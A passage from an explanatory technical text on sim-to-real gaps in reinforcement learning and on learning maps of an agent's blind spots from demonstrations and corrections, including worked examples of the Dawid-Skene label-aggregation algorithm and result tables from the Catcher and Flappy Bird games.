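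Gap(π) = V(best policy for M*, M*) − V(π, M*).

The worst possible loss in a run of H steps grows in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of the randomized policy grows only roughly as the square root of H. A run that is 100 times longer then has about 10 times the total loss and about a tenth of the loss per step. If every pair of simulators differs noticeably in at least one situation, the loss grows more slowly still.

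Part of the proof bounds the randomized policy's loss in each simulator, including the one that matches the real world. Suppose some strategy, such as identifying the simulator and then acting accordingly, loses at most C in each of the M simulators. Its total loss is then at most M·C. The randomized policy has the best average return, so its total loss is no larger. No loss can be negative, so the policy's loss in any single simulator is at most M·C.

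The last step works only if the real world is one of the M simulators. Otherwise, the sum has no term for it and the bound does not cover it. For continuous ranges of parameters, Chen and colleagues relax the condition a little. Training must have a positive chance of drawing a simulator close to the real world, and the policy must earn a similar return in both. A real road with ambulances does not meet this condition if the simulator has none and the policy's rare mistakes around them lower its return enough.

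The theory also assumes that the agent sees the full state within each simulator and is unsure only which simulator it is in. Because the simulator stays the same for the whole run, the agent can gradually learn which one it is. A missing feature violates this assumption. Whether a white vehicle is an ambulance changes from one vehicle to the next, so learning about one doesn't help the car identify another.

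Finally, the theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average, so no mistake is permanent. A serious road accident can be permanent. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. For example, an agent might face two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward at every later step and the other to nothing, and the two simulators differ in which is which. If the agent can't tell beforehand which simulator it is in, it will lose at least half of the possible reward in one of them, however long the run.

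Randomization can work even when the theory's conditions do not hold, and in practice it often works on machines that match no simulator exactly. But the theory does not guarantee that it will work when the designer has left out a feature.

### Inferring a hidden parameter from recent motion

The square-root result also depends on the policy having memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy without memory can't identify which simulator it is in. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) shows how much a policy can achieve with a short memory.

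Kumar and colleagues trained their robot in two phases. In the first, the walking policy received 17 true values from the simulator, covering the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A neural network compressed these into eight numbers, which the policy used to adjust its gait. The real robot has no access to the true values, so in the second phase another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. This is possible because a leg that receives a given command moves differently under a heavy load or on slippery ground.

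In simulated tests with slightly wider parameter ranges than in training, the robot succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for a policy trained for robustness without the eight numbers and 76.2 percent for one that received the true values. So half a second of motion recovered most of what was hidden. The real robot, with its feet wrapped in plastic, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 percent of runs. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the estimates shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted while the ground was slippery.

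The robot's training included no sinking ground, vegetation or stairs, yet it walked on sand and mud without a failure and got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials. The number of trials was small, but the result is evidence against a strict version of the argument so far. A factor missing from the simulator need not cause failure if it disturbs the robot in much the same way as a factor the simulator includes. The eight numbers in the robot's estimate don't have to describe the ground correctly, as long as they lead to the right action. In the warehouse, forcing wetness into the friction value did harm because one value had to serve for every floor, whereas the walking robot keeps updating its estimate for the ground it is on.

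However, the robot had no camera, so it could respond to a disturbance only after feeling it. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes failed after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks caught several of its legs.

### Learning a correction to the simulator

Another way to deal with unlisted factors is to learn the simulator's errors directly. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) recommends this for effects that remain after parameter fitting, such as changes in the motors as they heat up. The usual form adds a learned term g to the simulator's prediction:

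next real state ≈ f_sim(state, action) + g(state, action).

*ASAP* corrects the action instead. It first trains policies in simulation to make a humanoid robot imitate human movements, then runs them on the real robot and records its motion with motion-capture cameras. When the recorded actions are replayed in the simulator, the robot drifts away from the recorded motion. *ASAP* trains a second network to alter each action so that the simulated robot stays close to the real one. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the network learns to weaken the commands. *ASAP* then retrains the original policy in the corrected simulator and runs it on the real robot without the second network.

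The learned correction doesn't require anyone to identify the cause of the error. In a test that used a second simulator in place of the real world, one second of replayed motion was off by an average of 81 millimeters without correction, 78 after system identification, which fits a chosen set of parameters, and 38 with the learned correction. On the real robot, retraining the policy reduced the tracking error from 61 to 50 millimeters for a kick, and from 159 to 112 for a movement that was not in the correction's training data. The real-robot tests compared the method only with the original policy, not with system identification.

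Two robots broke while the team was collecting the data. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded movements, so the researchers corrected only four ankle joints, using 100.

The correction is also limited because its only inputs are the robot's state and the action, and more data would not change that. If the warehouse robot has the same position, speed and braking command on wet and dry floor, the correction must give the same output for both, so it will learn another average. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) also estimates how the real surroundings differ from what the robot perceives. It needs no list of possible faults, but the designer still has to choose how disturbances can enter the robot's motion and observations.

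### Which missing features leave a trace in time

Memory and learned corrections both get their information from the machine's motion, so they can handle a missing feature if it changes that motion early enough for the agent to respond. A heavy payload or a worn motor easily meets this condition because it affects nearly every step.

A wet floor is a harder case. The warehouse robot can slow at up to about 2 meters per second squared on a wet floor and about 8 on a dry one. If it brakes gently, at 1, it slows the same way on both, so remembering how it slowed won't help it distinguish them. It could test the floor by braking hard in an open space, but it would learn only about the floor under its wheels, not about a puddle in front of the next shelf.

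The car responds to steering and braking the same way whether or not an ambulance is behind it, so the car's motion doesn't reveal the ambulance. The simulator already predicts that motion well, which leaves a learned correction nothing to correct. The ambulance changes which actions are acceptable, and a recording of positions and speeds doesn't contain that information. The same is true of the bad fruit in Catcher.

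*Physical AI* (2026) sorts the differences between simulation and reality by the remedy they need. In its terms, the wet floor is a gap in dynamics caused by a missing mechanism, which better physics helps to close. The absence of ambulances is a gap in distribution, meaning that the robot meets objects its training didn't cover, and better physics doesn't help with that.

Common measures of how well a simulator matches reality can also fail to detect such a gap. Replaying a real drive past an ambulance in simulation would show almost no error, because the car's movements match. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe measuring the correlation, across a set of policies, between scores in simulation and scores in the real world. If every policy ignores ambulances and loses the same number of points for it in the real world, the correlation is still 1.

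## What demonstrations and corrections reveal about an agent's errors

Neither the simulator nor the car's own motion gives any sign of the ambulance, so the agent needs help from someone who can see it. In the approach of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, this helper, called the oracle, can give demonstrations by doing the task while the agent records what happens, or corrections by supervising the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Both take up the oracle's time, so the agent gets a fixed number of labels, each marking its action in one situation as acceptable or unacceptable. The agent has to use these labels to learn the probability that each possible observation is a blind spot, even though most observations will have no label.

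### Mapping errors instead of retraining the policy

Using the same data to train a better policy would still leave the agent taking the same action for vans and ambulances, whether it learned from rewards or by copying a human driver.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, with equal probability. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student starts in the middle and can see only a short distance, so the teacher seems to it to choose left or right at random. A student that imitates the teacher as closely as possible therefore steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are 10 steps away and the student can see 1 step ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with 9 for a student that picks one direction and keeps going.

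*RAIL* (2026) shows that, in general, a student's imitation error can't reach zero if the teacher acts differently in two states that look identical to the student. Its method trains teachers that are compatible with what the student can observe. This may suit a robot that learns from another program, but a human driver demonstrating for a car should still pull over for ambulances, even if the car can't detect them.

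The right response to a large white vehicle depends on which vehicle it is. A blind-spot map avoids the problem because it only has to show whether driving on is *ever* unacceptable, an easier question with a single answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also expect the map to help engineers, who have to know where a policy fails before they can improve the representation behind it.

### Why the agent needs an observable clue

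The approach depends on the assumption that blind spots correlate with features the agent has, as ambulances do with size.

Suppose the car meets 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are large and 10 are ambulances. If all the ambulances are large, the map can flag large vehicles, and the car needs help with 200 vehicles instead of 1,000. It will still request help with 190 vehicles that aren't ambulances, because the map uses the same features as the policy and can't distinguish ambulances from other large vehicles.

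Now suppose that ambulances come in every size and color, in the same proportions as other traffic. Then one percent of the vehicles that produce each observation are ambulances, so every observation is a blind spot. The map gives the same probability everywhere, so the car can only ask for help all the time or not at all.

The correlation also lets the agent learn about more observations from a small number of labels. If errors depend on vehicle size, an error label for a large white vehicle in the rain is also evidence about large white vehicles at dusk. If blind spots were scattered randomly among the observations, each label would inform the agent about only one observation, and it would need labels for all of them.

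Research on imitation has reached a similar conclusion. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) cites "no-go" results for learners that copy a better-informed expert. If a feature influences the expert but doesn't affect anything the learner observes, the learner may be unable to connect the expert's actions to its own observations. The paper itself studies problems in which the learner can copy the expert better as it observes more.

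### Conflicting labels and false alarms

The oracle judges an action in a real state, but the agent has to attach the resulting label to an observation. This introduces up to two kinds of noise.

*State-representation noise* occurs when one observation gets conflicting labels because it stands for several real states. For example, a self-driving car that represents both vans and ambulances as "large white vehicle" may get an "acceptable" label for driving past a van and an "unacceptable" one for driving on in front of an ambulance.

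These labels are not equally informative. One reliable "unacceptable" label proves that the observation is a blind spot, whereas no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is safe, since the dangerous state may simply not have come up yet. If 0.5 percent of large white vehicles are ambulances and the car meets them at random, the probability that k labels in a row are all "acceptable" is

0.995^k.

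This is still 37 percent after 200 labels and drops to 5 percent only after about 600.

*Action-mismatch noise* consists of false error labels that arise when the agent and the oracle choose different but equally acceptable actions. For example, a car might slow down behind a cyclist where the human driver would change lanes to pass. If the car can only compare its action with the driver's, it records an error even though both actions are fine. A map built directly from these labels would flag many safe observations, so the agent first combines the labels for each observation using a statistical estimate of how noisy they are.

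### Five ways of collecting labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare five types of feedback. With corrections, the simulator policy controls the agent and the oracle supervises. If the oracle interrupts, the agent records "unacceptable" and takes the alternative action the oracle specifies. Otherwise, it records "acceptable".

In demonstrations, the oracle chooses every action, and the agent works out what it would have done at each step. The simpler version treats the agent's action as acceptable if it matches the oracle's and unacceptable if it doesn't. In the other version, the oracle later reviews all the mismatches and judges whether the agent's action would also have been acceptable. This review removes the action-mismatch noise but requires extra work from the oracle.

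The other two types are baselines in which a program draws real states at random. The oracle then either judges the agent's action directly or gives its own action for comparison.

| Feedback | Who chooses the states | Meaning of an "unacceptable" label | Action-mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Simulator policy, until the oracle interrupts | The oracle rejected the agent's action | No |
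| Demonstrations, compared by action | Oracle | The agent would have acted differently | Yes |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | Oracle | The oracle rejected the agent's action afterwards | No |
| Random states, judged | Random draw | The oracle rejected the agent's action | No |
| Random states, compared by action | Random draw | The agent would have acted differently | Yes |

All five carry state-representation noise, because the agent files every label under an observation that may stand for several states.

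The random baselines are impractical. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that a person would not give feedback on randomly chosen states, and collecting such feedback on a road would mean staging encounters with ambulances at every distance and speed. But the baselines let researchers separate the effect of noisy labels from the effect of who chooses the states.

### Strict and lenient oracles

In these experiments, the oracle is a program that accepts an action if the gap between its Q-value and the best action's is below a cutoff.

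Suppose that in some state moving left is worth 40, staying put 39 and moving right −20. The strict oracle accepts only moving left, while a lenient one with a cutoff of 5 also accepts staying put. If the agent would have stayed put and the demonstrator moved left, the mismatch is a true error under the strict oracle and a false alarm under the lenient one. A lenient oracle therefore produces more action-mismatch noise, as well as leaving fewer blind spots.

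The oracle's strictness also affects where a corrected agent goes. A strict oracle overrides every action that isn't optimal, so the agent follows practically the same path as a demonstrator who started from the same place. A lenient oracle lets the agent follow its own policy until it is about to do something seriously wrong.

### The results in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measure the quality of the maps with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged observations that really are blind spots, and recall is the share of blind spots that the map flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

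F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. If one observation in 20 were a blind spot, a map that flagged every observation would have perfect recall but an F1 of only about 0.1.

The scores below are for Catcher, the game in which some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. "Seen" observations are those that came up during feedback. The scores for "unseen" observations, which did not come up, test whether the map generalizes.

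| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared by action | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, compared by action | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

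With a strict oracle, random sampling gives an almost perfect map of the agent's blind spots, and methods that don't sample randomly score less than half as much. Noisy labels can't be the main reason for this gap. When the states are random, comparing actions works as well as judging them directly. But when the agent compares actions in the demonstrator's states, the score falls from 0.997 to 0.487 with a strict oracle and from 0.837 to 0.209 with a lenient one, even though the labels mean the same thing and only the choice of states differs.

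Corrections and demonstrations score about the same with a strict oracle, as expected if they follow nearly the same paths. With a lenient oracle, corrections score far higher than demonstrations. They also score higher than they do with the strict oracle, but this comparison is less meaningful because the two oracles define different sets of blind spots. Random sampling scores somewhat lower with the lenient oracle than with the strict one, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute to having fewer blind spots to learn from.

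### Why careful behavior leaves gaps in the data

Suppose a bad fruit is falling three units to the right of the paddle. A good demonstrator sees that it is bad and moves left, so the recording covers distances of three, four and five units. Without correction, the simulator policy would move right until the paddle was directly under the fruit. A lenient corrector might let the paddle come within one unit before stopping it. The corrected run therefore gets closer to the fruit than the demonstration does, but neither includes a state with the paddle directly underneath.

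The same pattern appears in Flappy Bird. Flying high is dangerous at copper pipes, so a demonstrator flies low from the start. When the oracle corrects the agent instead, the agent flies a little too high before the oracle brings it down, which is closer to what the agent would do on its own.

The example also explains why reviewing the demonstrations made the map worse when the oracle was lenient. Three or more units from the fruit, the agent would have moved towards it and the demonstrator moved away, so the unreviewed recording contains error labels. The lenient oracle then reviews these mismatches and judges that one step towards the fruit from that distance would have been acceptable. This makes the labels more accurate, but it leaves so few error labels that the agent greatly underestimates how common blind spots are.

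The missing states distort the labels for other states too. The demonstrator still moves under good fruit on the right half of the screen, which the agent can't distinguish from being under bad fruit. The demonstrator's action matches the agent's own, so the agent records "acceptable". The most dangerous observations in the game can therefore receive only "acceptable" labels, which helps explain why scores are low even for observations the agent has seen.

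The earlier estimate that about 600 "acceptable" labels would be fairly good evidence of safety relied on vans and ambulances appearing among the labels in their natural proportions. A careful driver's demonstrations violate this assumption because the driver pulls over while the ambulance is still some way behind. Recordings of someone driving on with a large white vehicle close behind would therefore come almost entirely from vans, and even 10,000 of them would be weak evidence about ambulances.

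Imitation learning has the same coverage problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that one mistake can take a learner into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. Their algorithm, DAgger, has the expert label the states the learner reaches. This requires letting the learner make mistakes, which is harmless in the video games they used but could be dangerous in a car on a road.

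### Carrying error labels forward

Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) test whether coverage is what limits corrections. They let the simulator policy play the changed version of Catcher without interruption while the oracle labeled its actions. The resulting map was much more useful, judged by the reward of an agent that used it to decide when to ask for help. This supports the coverage explanation, but nobody could safely collect data this way outside a game.

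Their remedy is to predict the states that the oracle prevented. It has three steps:

1. The agent collects corrections as usual, and the oracle keeps it out of danger.
2. From the same data, the agent estimates a transition model, T(o, a, o′), which gives the probability that observation o′ follows when it takes action a after observation o.
3. For every error label, the agent uses this model to predict where it would have gone over the next few steps without the interruption, and gives those observations error labels as well.

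In the example, the corrector stops the paddle one unit from the bad fruit. The model predicts that the next step would have put the paddle directly under the fruit, so this observation now has an error label as well as the safe labels from good fruit. In Catcher, the method did about as well as the unsafe, uninterrupted run. In Flappy Bird, it brought the agent's reward closer to the best possible.

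The extra labels can be wrong, because some of the predicted observations may be safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a few wrong labels to get a more cautious agent, and suggest that labels could weaken the further forward the agent carries them. A harder problem is that the transition model uses only the agent's own features, so it has the same blind spots as the policy. This does no harm in Catcher, where good and bad fruit fall in the same way, but for the warehouse robot that can't tell a wet floor from a dry one, the model would mix short stops with long slides and might carry the labels to the wrong places.

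How far forward to carry a label is a question that Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) take up in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. Their system shows a human supervisor where the agent is heading over the next 10 steps, or about one second. If the person takes over, the system assumes that they would also prefer the same correction to the agent's action in the first L predicted states. Cai and colleagues train the policy on these preferences instead of learning a map of its errors, but they face the same trade-off. They prove that the agent's performance falls short of the human's by at most the order of

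√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε is the error left over from training. The term δ_pref measures how far the carried-forward corrections depart from what the person would have done, and it grows with L. The term δ_dist measures how much the labeled states differ from those the agent visits, and it shrinks as L increases. In a driving simulator, the best value of L was four steps, or 0.4 seconds, and success fell at longer horizons.

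Cai and colleagues also tested the method with real people as supervisors. After 10,000 training steps, about 2,900 of them under human control, the agent reached its destination in 76 percent of test drives, compared with 46 percent for the best of the other methods. But because the preview helps people step in earlier, the agent gets even fewer labels from the dangerous states, and Cai and colleagues rely on the predicted states to fill that gap.

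### Adding corrections to demonstrations

Demonstrations are usually easier to get than corrections, because the oracle only has to do the task, not supervise an agent. The second remedy in the 2020 paper therefore combines demonstrations with a limited session in which the oracle supervises the agent. In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues started with 250 demonstration labels and added increasing numbers of correction labels. This considerably improved both the F1 score on seen observations and the agent's reward when it could ask for help. In Flappy Bird, they started with 1,000 demonstration labels, and the reward also rose.

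Corrections add states closer to the danger, and their labels contain no action-mismatch noise. Combining demonstrations with corrections worked much better than asking the demonstrator to review mismatches, which improves the labels but covers the same safe states.

Some evidence from physical robots suggests that the timing of corrections also matters. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator of a robot arm a headset that displays the arm's planned movements in the room. The operator takes over when the plan looks wrong and hands back control when it looks right again. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps predicting its own actions, and the system pairs each prediction with the operator's action. This resembles comparing demonstrations by action, except that the operator can see the agent's plan and signals disapproval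 by staying in control.

Jiang and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations of four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, and then added five episodes of corrections. Their method's average success rate was 70.3 percent for one type of policy and 76.9 percent for another, compared with 44.0 and 57.8 percent for HG-DAgger, an older method that also learns from human takeovers. Both methods used corrections, so the difference is due to how they collected and used them. The researchers also retrained the policy and didn't design the tasks around a missing feature, so the result does not test a blind-spot map.

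### From simulated oracles to people

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used an oracle that knows the value of every action, applies the same cutoff every time and responds instantly. Human supervisors do none of this reliably, and the researchers list tests with real users as future work.

They expect delay to be a particular problem. If a car is traveling at 15 meters per second and the supervisor takes a second to react, the correction comes 15 meters after the mistake. The agent then labels the mistake "acceptable" and may label a correct action "unacceptable". Corrections would lose their main advantage, that an error label is always true.

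A common fix is to assume that the error began shortly before the person intervened. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that counts states as bad from shortly before a person takes over until shortly before they hand back control. But the delay before a person intervenes varies. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), supervisors step in once the agent's accumulated error exceeds a threshold. Distraction raises this threshold, so a focused supervisor reacts promptly, while a distracted one reacts only to critical errors or not at all.

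A distracted supervisor behaves much like a lenient oracle, but their silence doesn't mean approval. An agent that treats every uninterrupted action as acceptable can't tell the two apart. *MILE* (2025) tries to address this by modeling how people decide whether to intervene.

People also make outright mistakes. For example, a remote assistant told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. A wrong "acceptable" label does limited damage because no number of such labels proves an observation safe, but a wrong "unacceptable" label does more if the agent treats a single one as proof that the observation is unsafe.

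Observations in the two games are also very small, with three numbers in Catcher and five in Flappy Bird, so the same observation recurs often and collects many labels. Camera images are rarely identical, so each might have one label or none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar observations before combining their labels, but did not test this. The approach can also need a lot of data, even though demonstrations provide a label at every step. Some Catcher experiments used 50,000 labels.

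## Learning from noisy labels when blind spots are rare

After collecting feedback, an agent has a list of labels for each observation it encountered, such as nine "acceptable" labels and one error label. It must estimate from each list whether the observation is a blind spot, then extend these estimates to observations without labels.

One correct error label is enough to show that an observation is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that it is safe. If 2 percent of the real states behind an observation are dangerous, there is a 36 percent chance that 50 randomly labeled states include no dangerous ones. The agent needs 149 labels for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous state. If one observation in ten is a blind spot of this kind, an observation whose 50 labels are all "acceptable" still has about a 4 percent chance of being one.

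A majority vote handles such lists badly. In this example, "acceptable" labels outnumber error labels by about 49 to 1, so the vote is "safe" even when the list contains proof of danger. Treating any error label as proof of danger also fails if the agent got its labels by comparing its actions with a demonstrator's, because some mismatches are harmless. The agent has to estimate how often error labels occur in safe observations and in blind spots, without knowing which observations are which.

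### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Medical records pose a similar problem, because they contain errors and often nobody knows the right answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose this algorithm because it has few parameters, copes with sparse data and has worked consistently well on other problems. They treat the repeated labels for one observation as answers from different observers.

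The algorithm estimates three numbers. The prior, α, is the share of observations that are blind spots. The other two, p_B and p_S, are the rates at which error labels occur in blind spots and in safe observations. Together these rates fill in a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class:

| True class | "Acceptable" label | Error label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − p_S | p_S |
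| Blind spot | 1 − p_B | p_B |

For an observation with n labels, e of them error labels, let w be the estimated probability that it is a blind spot. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with the share of error labels, w = e/n, for every observation.
2. Estimate the prior and the confusion matrix from the current values of w, summing over all observations:
   - α = average of w
   - p_B = Σ w·e / Σ w·n
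   - p_S = Σ (1 − w)·e / Σ (1 − w)·n
3. Re-estimate w for every observation by Bayes' rule:
   - w = α·B / (α·B + (1 − α)·S)
   - where B = p_B^e · (1 − p_B)^(n − e) and S = p_S^e · (1 − p_S)^(n − e)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

In step 2, an observation with w = 0.3 counts as three-tenths of a blind spot and seven-tenths of a safe observation. In step 3, B and S measure how well each class explains the observation's labels.

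Suppose that step 2 has produced a prior of 0.1, with error labels at a rate of 0.3 in blind spots and 0.05 in safe observations. For an observation with 2 error labels out of 10, step 3 gives

w = 0.1 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ / (0.1 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ + 0.9 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) = 0.26.

With the same rates, other numbers of error labels give these results:

| Error labels out of 10 | Probability of a blind spot | Majority vote |
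|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.04 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.26 | Safe |
| 3 | 0.74 | Safe |
| 4 | 0.96 | Safe |

Error labels are six times as common at blind spots as elsewhere, so each one multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 6. Each "acceptable" label multiplies them by about 0.74. Three error labels therefore outweigh seven "acceptable" ones, although a majority vote would classify the observation as safe.

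The algorithm finds such rates from the labels alone, without being told which observations are dangerous. Suppose four observations have ten labels each, of which 0, 0, 1 and 4 are error labels. The starting values of w are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Step 2 turns them into a prior of 0.125 and error rates of 0.34 for blind spots and 0.09 for safe observations. Step 3 updates w to 0.006, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.78. A second round raises the last value to 0.98 and leaves the others below 0.04, which separates the fourth observation from the rest.

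This alternation of two steps is an example of expectation maximization, or EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply EM to ratings of chatbot answers in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They point out that no round can make the model fit the labels worse. But EM can settle on a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve even though a better one exists. The starting values also matter because the model would fit the labels equally well if the two classes swapped names. Starting with the share of error labels steers EM towards the solution in which the observations with more error labels are the blind spots.

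The agent also needs enough labels per observation to estimate α, p_B and p_S. With only one label per observation, it knows only the overall share of error labels, which countless combinations of the three values could produce. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative annotators are enough if their answers are independent given the truth. By the same reasoning, the agent needs at least three labels for many of its observations.

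### When every error label is true

Corrections and reviewed demonstrations contain no action-mismatch noise, so a safe observation can never receive an error label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix the safe row of the confusion matrix at 100 percent "acceptable" and 0 percent error. This sets p_S to zero and leaves only the prior and p_B to estimate.

With p_S at zero, S is zero for any observation that has an error label, and step 3 returns a probability of exactly 1. For an observation with k "acceptable" labels and no error labels, it returns

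w = α·(1 − p_B)^k / (α·(1 − p_B)^k + 1 − α).

With p_B at 0.3, ten "acceptable" labels reduce the probability of a blind spot from a prior of 10 percent to 0.3 percent. The algorithm thus reproduces the asymmetry between the two kinds of label. No such constraint holds for demonstrations that the agent can only compare with its own actions, so the algorithm has to estimate both rows.

### From labels to a map

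Aggregation gives each observation an estimated class and a confidence. In the worked example, 2 error labels out of 10 produce a "safe" example with a confidence of 0.74, and 3 produce a "blind spot" example with the same confidence. A classifier trained on these examples then predicts the class of any observation, including those the agent has never encountered.

Blind spots are usually rare, which makes it difficult to train a classifier to find them. If they account for 5 percent of the examples, a classifier that labels everything as safe is 95 percent accurate but finds no blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore oversample, repeating the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally large. Their classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a different random part of the data and then vote. Examples with higher confidence count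 for more in training.

To choose the forest's settings, such as the depth of its trees, the researchers try random combinations. They test each combination with three-fold cross-validation, training on two-thirds of the data, testing on the remaining third, and rotating until each third has served as the test. The settings with the highest average F1 score win. (They don't specify whether they copy the blind spots before or after splitting the data. If before, copies of one example could land in both the training and the test part and make the score look better than it is.)

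Suppose the agent has 1,000 labeled observations in the final round and the estimated prior is 0.05. It sets aside 30 percent, or 300. The other 700 contain about 35 blind spots and 665 safe observations, so each blind spot has to appear 19 times to balance the classes.

Balancing inflates the forest's scores, because half of its training examples are now blind spots. For an ideal classifier, a score of 0.5 on the balanced data would correspond to a real probability of 5 percent, and a score of 0.95 to a real probability of 50 percent. To correct for this, the agent tries different thresholds on the 300 observations it set aside and picks the one that flags a share of them equal to the estimated prior. Here it would flag the 15 highest-scoring observations.

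Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this step calibration, but it adjusts only the threshold. The scores remain inflated, so an agent can't treat them as probabilities. If the prior is correct, the agent flags exactly as many observations as there are blind spots, so it raises one false alarm for every blind spot it misses, and precision equals recall. The researchers acknowledge that this gives a dangerous mistake the same weight as an unnecessary request for help, and that a different threshold makes sense where mistakes do more harm.

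If the estimated prior is too low, the agent can miss blind spots even if the forest ranks the observations perfectly. With an estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, for example, it would flag only 3 of the 300 observations and miss at least 12 of the 15 blind spots.

Oversampling copies examples without adding new information. If all 35 blind spots in the training data are large vehicles at dusk, the forest may learn that dusk is dangerous, and 19 copies of each won't correct it. Oversampling also repeats labeling errors. If aggregation wrongly marks a safe observation as a blind spot, that error appears 19 times too, and the confidence weights reduce its influence only if the algorithm was unsure of the label. For more complex problems, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which creates varied new examples from existing ones.

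### How much aggregation helps

To measure what the Dawid-Skene algorithm contributes, the researchers replaced it with two simpler methods and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Majority vote gives each observation its most frequent label. The other method, "all labels", passes every label to the classifier as a separate example. They tested the methods on Catcher with labels from comparing actions, because simple methods have the most trouble with that kind of noise. They ran the test 25 times and weighted the F1 score toward observations that the simulator policy visits often.

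When a program picked the states at random, the Dawid-Skene algorithm did much better than both alternatives, whether the oracle was strict or lenient. Majority vote called most observations safe. The rates from the worked example show how large the difference can be. A blind spot with ten labels and an error rate of 0.3 has a 62 percent chance of getting at least three error labels, which is enough for the algorithm to flag it. Its chance of getting the six that a majority requires is under 5 percent. With a prior of 0.1, the algorithm's F1 score would be about 0.72 and that of majority vote about 0.09. (This calculation assumes that the algorithm has found the correct rates.)

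"All labels" did badly because it estimated the prior poorly. If a tenth of the observations are blind spots, which get error labels 30 percent of the time, and safe observations never get them, only 3 percent of all labels are error labels. An agent that used 3 percent as the share of blind spots would set its threshold far too high.

All the methods scored lower with demonstrations, as expected given the gaps in a careful demonstrator's data. The Dawid-Skene algorithm still did well compared with the alternatives when the oracle was strict, but with a lenient oracle it did no better than majority vote, though both did much better than "all labels".

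The advantage disappears because a lenient oracle produces more action-mismatch noise. If this noise raises the rate of error labels from 0.05 to 0.25 for safe observations while the rate for blind spots stays at 0.3, an observation with three error labels out of ten has a 0.11 probability of being a blind spot, instead of 0.74. That is hardly more than the prior. Demonstrations can be worse, because the most dangerous observations in Catcher may receive only "acceptable" labels. The algorithm doesn't know which observations are truly blind spots, so it can't detect that the labels are misleading.

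Ramakrishnan and colleagues report similar trends for Flappy Bird. The evidence for the algorithm is strongest with feedback on randomly chosen states, which is the least practical kind to collect.

### Imperfect demonstrators

The demonstrator in these experiments always took the best action. In the 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced it with one that picked a random action from those the oracle accepted, which is closer to how people behave. They also tested a simulator policy with too little training. The table shows the results in Catcher with 50,000 labels. The last two columns are for an agent that asks the oracle what to do whenever its map flags a blind spot.

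| Demonstrator | Simulator policy | Aggregation accuracy | F1, seen observations | Reward | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Imperfect | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Undertrained | 0.388 | 0.333 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Imperfect | Undertrained | 0.944 | 0.481 | 17.7 | 9% |

With an optimal demonstrator and an optimal policy, the algorithm misclassified more than half of the observations. Imperfect demonstrations nearly doubled its accuracy, even though they contain more false error labels.

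An optimal demonstrator makes safe observations look like two different groups. On the left half of the screen, where all fruit is good, the agent and demonstrator always agree, so there are no error labels. On the right half, the agent sometimes takes an acceptable action that isn't the best one, which gives safe observations there error labels. The algorithm looks for two classes and separates the observations with no error labels from all the others, so it classifies many safe observations on the right as blind spots.

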